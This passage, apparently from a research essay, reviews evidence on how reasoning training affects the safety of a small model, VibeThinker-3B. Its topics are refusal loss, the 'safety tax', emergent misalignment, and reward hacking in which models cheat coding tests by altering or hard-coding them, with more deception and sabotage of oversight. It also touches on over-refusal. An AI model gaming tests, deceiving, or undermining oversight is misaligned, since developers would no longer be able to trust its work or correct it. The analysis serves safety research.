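| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
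| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

Cho and colleagues report that RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, while imitation raised it by 24.8. They conclude that RLVR preserves safety. But the average fall comes entirely from the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused even before RLVR. In the other four RLVR models, the rate rose by about 2.4 points on average. The four-point rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

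Even the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is doubtful. On the largest set of prompts, the share of the REINFORCE++ version's answers that the first judge classified as harmful fell from 63% to 38%. But on a second automatic judge's harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, the average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76.

The 32-billion-parameter results still support the weaker conclusion that RLVR erodes refusals less than imitation does. From the same starting model, RLVR added 4 points to the rate of harmful answers, while imitation added 15 in one case and 34 in another. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. However, Cho and colleagues ran their own RLVR on GSM8K's school word problems, which is much lighter training than learning long solutions to competition problems. Lighter training would probably disturb refusals less whatever the method.

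*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found large rises in harmful answers after reasoning training. The team put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and had another model judge the answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 16.7% of them harmfully, and s1.1-32B, its version trained by imitation, 60.4%. Two other reasoning models of the same size answered 50.7% and 29.5% harmfully. The two teams used different judges, so their rates aren't comparable, but both found a large rise in s1.1-32B.

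Neither team tested a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and both tested imitation only on 32-billion-parameter models. Their results make it plausible that Weibo's long fine-tuning on other models' solutions weakened any tendency its model had to refuse requests. They don't show how much, or whether a 3-billion-parameter model would lose more than a larger one.

### Why a reward for mathematics might leave refusals alone

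Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let *r* be a way of responding to prompt *x*, and let $g_x(r)$ be its chance of earning the reward. The best possible outcome of RLVR with a KL penalty of strength β gives each response the probability

$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability before training and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If no response to a harmful request can earn the mathematics reward, *g* is zero for all of them. The exponential factor is then 1 throughout, and the model responds exactly as before.

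A model refuses less often if the reward favours compliance. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and the checker rewards compliance. With β at 1, compliance rises from 10% to about 23%. Cho and colleagues also prove an upper limit on such changes, but it can be loose. In this example the limit is 44 percentage points, while the actual change is 13.

The argument assumes that training on algebra does not affect responses to other prompts. In a real network, the same parameters produce every response, so a change that helps with algebra may also alter how the model responds to a harmful request. Whether it does is the point in dispute, and only measurement can settle it. The argument also relies on the KL penalty, which Weibo left out of its training.

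### The safety tax

Developers can teach refusal again after reasoning training, but this may make the model worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues call the loss a safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

$$T=\max\big(0,\ J_{\text{before}}-J_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where *J* is the model's average score on ordinary reasoning problems before or after the safety training.

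Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version, every response had the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the responses included long reasoning. The reasoning score in this table averages AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
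|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered it by only 7 points but left the model almost twice as likely to answer harmfully as it had been before reasoning training. The short refusals may have reduced reasoning more because their fixed, short thinking taught the model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so length alone may not be the cause.

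Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning without making its answers safer. Training on SafeChain lowered another reasoning model's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A low rate of harmful answers doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often their models refused harmless requests.

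### Rewarding safe reasoning directly

Huang and colleagues added safety by imitation, after reasoning training. *AlphaAlign* (2025) instead makes safety part of the reinforcement learning. The model reasons about whether a request is safe before answering, and earns a reward if its answer fits the request's label as safe or harmful. A second reward, for helpfulness, discourages it from refusing everything.

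Sun and colleagues split the safety reward into four parts, which credit the model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful when it refuses. The second part matters because a reasoning model can set out harmful details in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model on examples of safety reasoning and then select training prompts of moderate difficulty.

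They also train on mathematics, code and other ordinary problems at the same time. At each step they compute a gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\ g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−2, 3), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 3). The correction removes the part of the safety update that worked against reasoning and keeps the rest.

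Sun and colleagues claim that the method eliminates the safety tax and improves safety in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the gradient correction alone is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for small steps, and only as measured on the problems in the training mix, so an ability missing from that mix could still decline. The safety rewards are also less verifiable than the method's name implies. A language model assigns them using written guidelines, so the model in training could learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

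### Training on bad conduct

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is distinct from a loss of refusals, where the model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity.

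*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, where the prompts and the harmful content are both outside the subject of the training and a loss of competence doesn't explain the result. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't show emergent misalignment if it only gives more bad medical advice.

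*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the finding. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. In GPT-4o they found an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

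### How often small models become misaligned

Narrow training can also misalign small models. Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of answers were misaligned but only 1% were incoherent, so a general loss of coherence does not explain the misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), over 95% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 were aligned before it was trained on wrong advice. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned.

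Other attempts produced much less misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18% plus or minus 8. Diluting the bad examples may have prevented misalignment in the others.

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If a model's rate of deception rises from 20% to 36%, the shift is 0.16/0.80, or 0.20. The table gives averages over the datasets:

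| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in coherent answers, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |

Misalignment shows no clear relationship with model size here. The 4-billion-parameter model shifted about as much as the 32-billion one and less than the 70-billion one. However, models of up to 14 billion parameters lost more coherence than the larger ones, which complicates the comparison because the researchers scored misbehaviour only in coherent answers. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method did not modify.

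The measured rates also depend on the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in a critique called *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd material. Its coherent answers were scored as misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned bad conduct, though a rate of 40% is much stronger evidence.

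Surface features of the training data, such as answer length, also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. They then appeared to cure it with 40 examples of safe advice, after which further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. They saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, which supports treating emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as separate problems.

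### Honest mathematics and exploitable rewards

All of these experiments trained models on bad or odd material, or rewarded wrong answers. They don't show that training on mathematics with correct answers misaligns a model, and their controls are evidence against it. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers for 12 of their 13 datasets, and those models' misbehaviour hardly changed.

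One of the 13 datasets contains misaligned answers to mathematics problems. Models trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, but they became more deceptive, with a shift of 0.31. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%. A shift of this size would raise a model that started at 58% to about 71%.

Weibo's data probably contains some wrong answers too, because its labels for rewritten problems came from votes among other models. But occasional mistakes are very different from a dataset of deliberately bad answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment became visible only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The model VibeThinker-3B was trained from is a slight reason for caution, since *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the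 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, insecure code has caused emergent misalignment only in models specialised for programming.

Reward hacking is the more realistic route from ordinary specialised training to bad conduct, because the developer doesn't have to supply any bad examples. Domingues and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues among those in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment. The reward hacking in that study arose in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own products.

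OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding the tests. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Neither experiment produced broad misalignment, but cheating came with more deception, invented facts and sabotage of oversight. A flaw in a coding reward can therefore affect behaviour unrelated to code.

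Whether any of this applies to VibeThinker-3B depends on how often its training rewarded cheating. Xu and colleagues say they chose programming problems with reliable tests, which should have made cheating less common. Cheating is harder in mathematics, where the model has to give a final integer.

### A safety test for VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B appears to have no published safety test. Weibo's scores cover mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, but not refusing harmful requests. A model that fails to refuse such requests might still score well on the instruction-following test, IFEval, which rewards doing what the prompt asks.

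The safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, would be a good template for testing VibeThinker-3B. They include harmful requests that the model should refuse, and XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them. An overcautious model might refuse a safe question such as "How do I kill a Python process?" A classifier labels each response as a refusal or not. For VibeThinker-3B, the testers should also judge the chain of thought separately from the answer, and add ordinary questions like those of Domingues and colleagues to look for emergent misalignment.

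The comparison models matter as much as the prompts. Outside researchers could test VibeThinker-3B alongside its base model (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) and Alibaba's assistant version of that base. Weibo could add its checkpoints from each stage of training, which would show whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests during training or never tended to refuse them. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the standard error on a rate of 40% is about 1.5 percentage points, so a ten-point rise between two stages would be easy to detect.
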